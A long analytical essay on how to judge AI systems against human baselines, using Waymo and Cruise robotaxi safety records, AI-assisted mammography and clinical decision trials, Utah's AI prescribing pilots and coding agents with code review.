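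On the other side, The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies on Waymo's serious-injury rate, which is about a tenth of the human rate. That is strong evidence about serious injuries, but applying it to deaths assumes that deaths fall by the same proportion. If the two known fatal crashes are among Waymo's three serious ones, most of its serious crashes were fatal. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to question that assumption.

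### New software and new cities

The formula also assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, but a software update can change it. Koopman told Zipper that bad software could suddenly make the cars deadly, and that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because dividing them into smaller groups makes the statistics weaker, and says that recent miles make up most of the total anyway.

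Judging each software version only on its own miles can provide enough evidence about injuries, but not about deaths. Suppose Waymo releases a major update every three months, or about every 50 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 190 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 34. A version that was no safer than people would stand out within a few weeks. But human drivers would have an average of only about half a death in 50 million miles, so each version would be replaced before there was enough evidence about deaths. A regulator has to pool the versions and assume they are similar, or rely on other tests.

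Automated cars can face new situations in new cities. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and none of the cities in its figures gets much snow. Its record is therefore decent evidence of how safe its cars would be in another warm city with similar streets, but weak evidence for a city where the roads freeze.

A company may also discover a problem only where somebody is looking for it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) says the school bus incidents were reported in Atlanta and Austin, while the Los Angeles school district said it had no documented incidents. But Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*), so the difference may partly reflect better detection.

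### The stopped school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, at least on ordinary two-lane roads. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around one. NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October, and Waymo changed its software, but similar incidents continued.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo assures Austin's school district that it has updated the software to fix the problem |
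| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles for the software fault |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes another stopped bus in Austin |
| 23 January | The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, opens its own investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a review of whether the recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles |

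By late January, Austin had recorded 23 incidents and Atlanta nine, according to Blad. In an earlier letter, Austin ISD, the city's school district, had counted 19, or about 1.5 a week. Five of those happened after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix.

The fix may still have helped. The fleet has grown, and the period after the fix may be longer than the one before it. Austin's count rose by only four between the letter and late January, although that period included the Christmas holidays. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but schools were closed for part of that time too. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't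 work out whether the rate fell.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company was "confident that our safety performance around school buses is superior to human drivers". Koopman estimates that the cars are "perhaps 10x worse" than people in these situations, and calls their performance "shockingly bad" in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

Peña's evidence was that Waymos meet thousands of school buses a week and that none of the incidents had caused a collision. He didn't give a violation rate for Waymo or for people. The lack of collisions is also weak reassurance, because with only 32 recorded incidents, the formula for rare events rules out only a collision risk above about 9% per incident. A driver who hit a child in one in 20 such incidents could easily have the same record.

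The public data supporting Koopman's argument are imperfect too. Austin had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing school buses since August 2025, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo's 19 were about one in 350 of these. Waymos were no worse than average if they also made up one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, but ten times worse if they made up one in 3,500.

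School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* gives a rate per vehicle instead. One in four Waymos passed a bus illegally, compared with one in 263 ordinary vehicles, which makes the Waymos about 65 times worse. This comparison is too harsh on Waymo, because a robotaxi works all day and probably meets far more buses than a car parked at an office all day. If a Waymo meets six times as many buses as an ordinary car, the ratio falls to about 11, close to Koopman's estimate. The difference would disappear only if a Waymo met about 65 times as many.

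The available evidence therefore suggests that Waymos were worse than the average Austin driver at this task in late 2025, though it is unclear by how much. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how often its cars met a bus that required them to stop, and how often they failed to stop or drove off too early.

The incident on 12 January was less one-sided. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and four others then drove past. The Waymo sent a query to a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the Waymo drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it.

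Several human drivers did no better, and a human made the decisive mistake. The comparison favors Waymo if the reference human is whoever was on the road that morning, but not if it is a competent and careful driver, who would have waited. The incident also shows that Waymo's record reflects both its software and its remote staff, so a regulator that tests only the software would miss failures like this one.

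### The Cruise collision

Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that competed with Waymo in San Francisco, had a more serious failure on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres), according to Understanding AI.

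Comparing the robotaxi with a human driver leads to different conclusions about the two parts of this event. The comparison favors Cruise in the first part. A human driver caused the original collision, and an attentive person in the robotaxi's place might also have been unable to stop before reaching her. A simulation could test whether a reference driver would have stopped in time after she landed in the lane.

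In the second part, the comparison counts heavily against Cruise. The car had already stopped, so reaction time no longer mattered, and a person who had just seen a pedestrian disappear under the bonnet would almost certainly have stayed put. The robotaxi pulled over, which is normally sensible after a collision, but not with someone under the car. A comparison that ended at impact would have left out this decision, which was the robotaxi's worst.

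Cruise paid the woman a settlement of roughly $10 million. California suspended the company's permits, and regulators later fined it after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the event. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. A good average safety record could not have resolved the regulators' problem, because they depend on companies to report their own failures accurately.

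### When every car makes the same mistake

Cars in a fleet share software, so a situation that one car can't handle may stop them all. Two fleets of 3,000 cars could both average one stall a day but pose different risks. In the first, each car has an independent 1-in-3,000 chance of stalling on any day, so about one car stalls daily and a tow truck collects it. In the second, no car stalls on most days, but on one day in 3,000 every car stalls at once, which could block ambulances across a whole city.

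Both kinds of fleet failure have already happened on a smaller scale. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and jammed major junctions. In April 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese operator Apollo Go stopped across Wuhan, including on freeways, which seems to have caused several crashes.

Shared faults also make past crash rates less informative. The second imaginary fleet would probably have a perfect record for years before its first bad day. Adding cars would increase its mileage quickly, but not its experience of rare events that affect the whole city, such as power cuts. A hundred million miles in ordinary conditions would be weak evidence of how the fleet would handle those events.

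The advantage is that one repair can reach every car. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that Americans illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, and the police have to deal with those drivers one at a time. Waymo could send its fix to more than 3,000 cars in a few weeks.

But the police in Austin found human drivers easier to correct than Waymos. An assistant police chief for the school district told The Texas Tribune that ticketed drivers tend not to reoffend, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". School Transportation News puts the human repeat rate at 1% and says that Waymos repeated the violation 24 times in seven months. This compares individuals with a fleet, which is unfair if each Waymo counts as a separate driver. It is fairer if the software counts as the driver, because a violation by one car suggests that the others could do the same.

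A software fix can also spread a new mistake. The former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings suggested that a flawed update might have caused the school bus problem. When Zipper asked Waymo about this, the company didn't address it directly but said it rigorously tests every major update.

A later accident shows how hard these fixes can be. In November 2025 a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the car stopped on his foot. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of the Cruise accident in San Francisco. If so, a rule that would have protected the woman in that accident made the teenager's accident worse.

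### The case for deploying early

If regulators wait until such problems are solved, people will keep dying in ordinary crashes. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares a policy of allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It models 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve.

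Deploying at 10% saved more lives in the short term in nearly all the scenarios. In the long term, waiting never resulted in fewer deaths, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The researchers estimated that early deployment could save thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

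Most of the benefit in a model like this comes from getting safer cars sooner. If there are about 35,000 road deaths a year and automated cars do a tenth of the driving, cars that are 10% safer than people save about 350 lives a year, and cars that are 75% safer save about 2,600. Getting the safer cars a year earlier therefore saves more lives than using the less safe ones for seven years.

The argument depends on early deployment making the cars improve faster, which is the reason RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* gives for putting them on the road sooner. This is plausible because cars on real streets encounter situations that engineers didn't think to simulate. But a company can also learn from cars with test drivers on board, so what it would learn from early deployment should be compared with what it would learn that way.

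A bad crash could also stop the learning. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that a public backlash might "put a stop to the industry". Cruise closed 14 months after its collision, though other companies kept going. If early deployment makes such a backlash more likely, a stricter threshold could save more lives in the end.

Kalra's own earlier work with Paddock raises another difficulty. By their method, it would take roughly 22 billion miles of driving to show that automated cars have 10% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. A regulator can't confirm before deployment that the cars meet the 10% threshold, and cars that seem 10% safer might be 10% more dangerous. Comparing injuries instead would take about 320 million miles, which is still a lot for a company that hasn't launched.

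Waymo cites RAND's modelling to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection, but its cars are now well past the 10% threshold for injuries. Its harder decision is how to respond to a specific failure when the fleet's average safety is already good.

### Who bears the risk, and which trips the cars replace

Total deaths can fall while the risk rises for some people. Suppose 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. After automated cars arrive, 50 die in cars and 30 on foot. Total deaths have fallen by 20%, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half, and the pedestrians may never have used the cars. Kalra and Groves' comparison adds up all road deaths, so this would count as an improvement.

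Waymo's record doesn't show such a shift for pedestrians as a whole, who have 93% fewer injury crashes with its cars than the human baseline predicts. But its published categories don't separate children from adults, so the risk to children getting off a bus could rise without much effect on the pedestrian total. A regulator should therefore ask for separate figures for the people most likely to face a higher risk, even where the numbers will be small.

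The comparison with a human driver also assumes that a person would otherwise have driven the trip. If a passenger would otherwise have taken the bus, the robotaxi adds a car to the road. Zipper gives the example of automated cars that are 20% safer but increase total driving by 30%. Crashes would then rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04.

A slightly different calculation suits a fleet that does only some of a city's driving. Let $g$ be the reduction in crashes per mile and $r$ the share of the fleet's miles that replace human driving. The fleet reduces total crashes only if

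$$r > 1 - g$$

Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers reduce total crashes only if more than 90% of their miles replace human driving. That threshold falls to 18% with Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes, and to 32% with the 68% reduction in crashes that the insurers' study found.

This is a realistic concern because Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. If half of the passengers would otherwise have driven themselves and the rest would have walked or taken a bus, only about 26% of the fleet's miles would replace human driving. On those assumptions, Waymo would reduce injury crashes but increase crashes overall. The result would be better for Waymo if many passengers would otherwise have taken ordinary taxis, which also drive around empty. It would be worse if people moved farther from work because the commute had become more pleasant.

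How much extra driving would cause a net increase in crashes depends on how much human driving Waymo's cars replace. If they replaced all of it, total mileage could rise about fivefold before injury crashes returned to their old level, but if they replaced none, every added mile would increase crashes. Waymo therefore uses the wrong threshold when it replies that it would have to increase total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. A city needs surveys of what passengers would have done without the cars, and crash figures per resident as well as per mile.

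### Rules that combine the evidence

The UN rules already take a mixed approach, requiring a manufacturer both to submit a safety case and to monitor its cars on the road, according to Sidley. It must investigate safety problems, report them to the authorities and use what it learns to update its account of the dangers. This fits Kalra and Paddock's advice that regulations should adapt as the technology does, since nobody can prove enough about safety before launch. But each kind of evidence suits a different decision.

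| Evidence | Decision it suits | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rates, by city and software version | Whether a service should continue or expand | School bus violations that hurt nobody |
| Investigations of single failures | Whether to restrict the cars in one situation until the company fixes it | How often the fleet prevents other crashes |
| Monitoring of violations, near misses and remote assistance | Whether a repair worked | Anything the company fails to detect or report |

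A regulator that looked only at rates would have ignored the school bus incidents. But if a regulator withdrew a fleet after any mistake a careful human wouldn't make, it would soon withdraw every fleet, and many crashes that the cars would have prevented would happen.

Austin's school district made a narrower request, that Waymo stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused. Granting the request could have increased injury crashes, because Waymo has about 2.7 fewer of them per million miles in Austin than the human baseline. If a ban during school hours moved 200,000 miles a month to human drivers, there would be about one extra injury crash every two months. The ban would also prevent about six illegal passes of school buses a month, at the rate the district first reported, though some of the replacement drivers would pass buses too.

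If we count only injuries, the ban is worthwhile only if at least one pass in 12 would have hit someone, which seems too high. But many injury crashes are minor, while a car that hits a child at full speed could easily kill. Parents can also reasonably object to their children bearing a risk for the benefit of other road users. A better restriction would keep Waymos off the bus routes only at those hours. It would prevent most of the violations and sacrifice much less of the cars' safety benefit.

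The regulator should also decide in advance what would end the restriction. By the formula for rare events, about 3,000 stops without a failure would show that the cars fail at fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of buses a week, so test drivers could probably collect that evidence within a few months, even with a small part of the fleet. Staged tests would help but wouldn't be enough alone. Austin's transport director offered buses to Waymo for tests in a parking lot in December 2025, and the violations continued after the software update that followed.

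The same approach could apply to updates. A company would first install new software on a small share of its cars, compare their injuries and violations with those of the rest, and update the rest only if the first cars did no worse. A fault would then reach 100 cars instead of 3,000. Testing updates this way also delays useful repairs, so a regulator should allow an urgent fix to go out faster if the company can show that keeping the old software is more dangerous.

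## Deciding whether to deploy AI in medicine and software

A screening service can randomly choose whose mammograms an AI will help to read, which a city can't easily do with robotaxi journeys. The two groups of patients should then differ only by chance, so the comparison can use real doctors treating real people instead of a hypothetical human. The trial still measures only an average, so it can't show whether other readers would have found a particular woman's tumour. But a hospital deciding whether to adopt the AI mostly needs that average.

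### How much worse is acceptable

A hospital may accept an AI that only matches its doctors, because the AI could save them time. No trial can prove that two methods are exactly equal, so researchers often test for non-inferiority. Before the trial, they fix a margin, the largest loss in performance they would accept in return for the AI's other advantages. They call the AI non-inferior if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in performance between the AI and the doctors stays within that margin.

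Suppose the outcome is missed cancers and the margin is 20%, so the AI group may have up to 1.2 times as many as the standard group. If two groups of equal size have $a$ missed cancers with the AI and $b$ without it, the ratio is $a/b$. An approximate interval runs from the ratio divided by $k$ to the ratio multiplied by $k$, where

$$k = e^{1.96\sqrt{1/a + 1/b}}$$

| Missed with AI | Missed without AI | Ratio | 95% interval | Non-inferior at a 20% margin? |
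|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.42 to 2.40 | Not shown |
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.32 | Not shown |
| 300 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.85 to 1.17 | Yes |
| 2,200 | 2,000 | 1.10 | 1.04 to 1.17 | Yes |

In the smallest trial the two groups did equally well, but the AI could still be missing more than twice as many cancers, so "no significant difference" may mean only that the trial was small. In the largest trial the AI did clearly worse, but by less than the margin, so it still counts as non-inferior. No statistical test can settle whether a 20% loss is tolerable, because that depends on what the hospital gets in return.

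### The Swedish screening trial

The largest test of this kind in breast screening is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the group without AI had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

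Two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard group. In the AI group, a program first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
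|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, which also reports a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. If workload means the number of readings, only about 12% of the mammograms in the AI group went to two radiologists.

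The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. Readers missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew afterwards. The rate in the AI-supported group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below the preset margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading was non-inferior.

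The trial narrowly showed non-inferiority. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If each group had had 88, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.34 and the trial would have failed. It would also have failed on its actual results if the margin had been 15%. The result makes a large increase in interval cancers unlikely, but it doesn't establish that AI reduces them, because the confidence interval includes 1.

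Finding more cancers may not benefit women, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer found between screenings. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at the next screening or later, if at all. The expert panel sees a sign of benefit in the fact that most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but small invasive cancers can also grow slowly. A fall in the number of cancers found at the next screening would be stronger evidence, because it would show that AI had led to earlier diagnoses.

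The same caution applies to sensitivity. The 80.5% is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number of all cancers that appeared, or 6.4 out of 7.95. Finding more harmless cancers at screening would increase both numbers and raise the sensitivity, even if the readers caught no more of the dangerous ones.

### What the trial could show that reader studies couldn't

A reader study can't show how many cancers everyone missed unless somebody follows the patients afterwards. In MASAI, cancers that both the radiologists and the program overlooked could still count as misses when the women developed symptoms. Cancer was also as rare as usual, and the radiologists knew that their decisions affected real patients.

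In the trial, the program was most useful for deciding which mammograms needed a second reader, a use that no comparison between an AI and a radiologist would have suggested. A hospital that knew only that the program was as accurate as one radiologist wouldn't know how the two would perform together, since radiologists might trust its low scores too much or waste time on its false alarms.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI provides little evidence about what would happen if a hospital removed the last radiologist. The trial's results don't show whether radiologists caught most of the program's mistakes or the program made few. They also don't transfer directly to the United States, where there is usually no second reading to eliminate.

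For breast screening, the earlier human comparisons were roughly right. In 2020, McKinney and colleagues found that a program was non-inferior to Britain's double reading on past mammograms. A service that replaced a reader with the program on this evidence alone might have done well, but it would have been guessing how people and the program would work together.

### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

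General medicine is a harder test, because a patient may have almost any condition and many patients get better whatever the clinician does. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built an assistant called AI Consult on an OpenAI language model. It checks the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to look at a red alert before continuing but can then ignore it.

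*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had a tool called AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed the records and judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Penda and OpenAI employees carried out the study, so a trial led by outsiders was a sensible next step.

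Patients' own reports changed much less. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevents one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. If that is a 16% reduction, reviewers must have found diagnostic errors in about a third of the visits without AI. Only 4.3% of the patients in that group said they weren't feeling better, so most of the errors had no effect that a patient would mention by phone, which helps explain why preventing some of them changed patients' reports so little.

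Reviewing records may also exaggerate the improvement in care. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write down missing details, and a reviewer may give a fuller note a better mark even if the patient received the same treatment. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when doctors judged the visits and 22% when a language model did, which suggests that a language model may rate work shaped by another model more favorably than doctors do.

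Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 52 clinicians to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Experts who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether each event counted as a treatment failure.

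| | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Reviewers more likely to rate the diagnosis appropriate | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Reviewers more likely to rate the treatment plan appropriate | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool in the first two rows, and one above 1 favours it in the others. In the treatment failure row, the raw rate was slightly higher with AI, but the odds ratio, which is adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, favours AI. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other group, while another contributed 90 and 585, so clinics with sicker patients could easily distort the raw rates.

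Reviewers again preferred the care that clinicians recorded with AI, but the trial didn't establish that patients did better. It had enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures, an ambitious target. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is still possible. According to University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths might take more than 100,000 patients.

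The researchers call the tool safe, but they set no non-inferiority margin. With a 20% margin, it would have passed on treatment failure, where the interval's upper limit is 1.08, but failed on hospital admissions and deaths, where the data are compatible with nearly twice the odds. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out rare harms.

Experts also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of those cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Testing the AI alone would not have shown how often clinicians didn't fully follow its advice. Earlier trials found a similar gap between the AI's performance and doctors' use of it, with GPT-4 outscoring doctors who had access to it.

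Individual stories can make the tool look more effective than the trial did. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credited AI Consult with helping her to act on it. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. The clinician may well be right, and the trial doesn't contradict her, because a child with an undetected defect might have seemed well for 14 days, in which case the trial would have recorded no failure. But nobody collects the stories in which the tool reassured a clinician who would otherwise have worried.

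On this evidence, comparisons between language models and doctors encouraged too much optimism about how much the models would improve patients' health. High scores on written cases led people to expect a large benefit, but the best trial in ordinary clinics found at most a modest one. The tool costs about four cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, so a clinic could still reasonably adopt it. The model dates from 2024, and a newer one might do better.

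### When there is no doctor

The people using AI Consult were clinical officers, not doctors. Kenya's primary care depends largely on these officers, who train for a three-year diploma, because sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in rich countries. A comparison with a family doctor would show how far care falls short of what a richer country provides, but not whether the tool helps these clinics' patients, who would otherwise see a clinical officer working without it.

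Without the AI, some people would see nobody. For them, an AI that is worse than a clinical officer may still be a great improvement, but it also attracts people who would otherwise have seen an officer. Suppose 50% of patients with some illness recover without care, 70% recover with an AI and 80% recover with a clinical officer. With the AI, 20 more people recover out of every 100 users who would have had no care, and 10 fewer recover out of every 100 who would have seen an officer. The AI does more good than harm if fewer than two-thirds of its users would have seen an officer.

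"Better than nothing" is therefore a fair defence only if most users would otherwise get no help. They might instead buy medicine from a pharmacist, borrow money for a bus to the hospital or wait a week. A health service can ask them what they would have done without the AI. It should also watch whether officials use the AI as a reason not to hire a clinician, since that would make the lack of one permanent.

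Patients need good care as well as access to it. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries are among people who had already reached the health system. An AI that gave more people access to poor advice would do little for these patients.

### Utah's prescription renewals

On 6 January 2026, Utah made an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. Patients can have trouble renewing prescriptions because of cost and a shortage of clinicians, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Running out of blood pressure tablets carries some risk, so a fair comparison between the AI and doctors includes the renewals that patients would otherwise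 get late or not at all.

Oversight loosens in stages. A doctor approves the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription goes out, then reviews those for the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone out. Later, doctors check a random sample. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, instead says that doctors verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a considerably stricter test.

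In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the scheme. Officials refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They invited the board to review the data with them, "specifically looking at AI-to-physician concordance rates", meaning how often the AI and the doctors agree.

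The AI prescribing pilot's early results looked good. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. TechTarget reports that doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results, in 9% of the recommended renewals. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

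Combining these figures gives agreement in about 85% of all cases. But if the doctors would have renewed the prescriptions that the AI was overcautious about, a program that approved every request without reading it would have agreed with them about 74% of the time. The 85% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, although the AI did better than such a program would have, and its mistakes were mostly on the cautious side.

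The figures also come from a small sample reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah has since started an independent review.

### Agreement is not the same as being right

If a doctor gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions about renewals right, an AI that gets all 100 right agrees with the doctor 90 times. An AI that repeats the doctor's ten mistakes and adds ten of its own also agrees 90 times, so the agreement rate is the same for a perfect AI and one that is wrong a fifth of the time. An AI that copied the doctor exactly would score 100% on agreement but be no more accurate than the doctor.

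The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the licensing board, says that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another. Matching that rate is a better standard than perfect agreement, since doctors often reasonably disagree. But it can't detect a mistake that the doctors and the AI share. If neither asks about a patient's new dizziness, both approve the tablets that are causing it, and the case counts as a success.

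The American College of Physicians similarly objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to work independently. It added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A doctor who reviews the AI's summary may be less likely to notice this than one who speaks to the patient. Reviewers who see the AI's recommendation first may also accept it too readily, so it would be better for some of them to decide before seeing it.

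Disagreements are more informative if somebody works out who was right and how much it mattered. Utah does some of this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the scheme's first months, says the company rated the risk in each disagreement as minor to moderate at worst. Nobody had reported a serious incident, but the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

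The absence of reported harm is weak reassurance, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report only the harm it learns about. A patient who collapses at home may never connect the collapse with a prescription renewal. Tracking patients' blood pressure, missed doses and hospital visits would provide much better evidence, especially if the state randomly assigned patients to the AI or the ordinary route.

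### What a clean record can show

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI issue new prescriptions, for acne. The company, Nolla Health, offers only creams and other topical treatments, and only to adults without severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the middle stage as covering 500 patients, which might mean the first two stages cover 600.

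If the doctors find no serious errors, such as mistaking another skin disease for acne, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about three divided by the number of patients, at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to road deaths.

| Patients without a serious error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

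After 100 cases without a serious error, the AI could still be making such errors in one patient in 33, and after 500, in one in 167. Even 500 cases would not show clearly how the AI compares with doctors. If doctors make a serious error in one in 1,000 such prescriptions, an AI with three times that error rate would still have about a 22% chance of making none in 500 patients.

This calculation assumes that the reviewing doctor notices every error. A doctor who sees the same photographs and the same patient's answers as the AI may make the same mistake, and no one may notice until weeks later, when the cream hasn't worked. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the first 500 and that the software stays the same. Early users may be young and comfortable with an app, and the company may change the software.

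These limits may be tolerable for acne creams. The AI can choose only from treatments that people approved in advance, most mistakes should be reversible, and waiting months for a dermatologist also has drawbacks. 500 reviewed cases without an error would be a much weaker reason to let an AI start patients on blood thinners. The number of cases reviewed should depend on how much harm an error could do and how quickly someone would notice it.

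Nolla Health says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. As with Doctronic, that figure doesn't measure how many patients got better. It could also be high partly because a short list of mild treatments gives clinicians little to disagree about.

The human comparison has misled people in two ways. Agreement rates make the AI look better tested than it is, which favours expanding the schemes too soon. Critics who compare the AI only with an attentive doctor overlook patients who run out of tablets, which favours keeping a service that already fails some people. A randomised comparison with the ordinary route would correct both mistakes, and Utah could begin one while doctors are still checking every decision.

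### Code that one person wrote and another reviewed

In many software companies, the right baseline for a coding agent is an engineer and a reviewer together, because one engineer writes a change and a colleague reads it before it reaches the customer. An agent that does as well as the engineer alone may not do as well as the two together. In the invented figures below, the agent and the engineer have the same rate of serious bugs.

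| | Serious bugs per 100 changes written | Share the reviewer catches | Bugs reaching customers per 100 changes | Changes a week | Bugs reaching customers each week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with reviewer | 5 | 60% | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Agent without reviewer | 5 | None | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Agent with the same review | 5 | 60% | 2 | 300 | 6 |
| Agent with hurried review | 5 | 30% | 3.5 | 300 | 10.5 |

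The agent has reached "human parity" in every row, but customers encounter 2.5 to 5 times as many bugs each week. To meet the old standard without a reviewer, the agent would have to introduce no more than two serious bugs per 100 changes.

Whether to count bugs per change or per week depends on how useful the extra changes are. If 300 changes give customers three times as many useful features, six bugs a week may be acceptable. If most of the changes rearrange code that already worked, customers get the bugs with little benefit.

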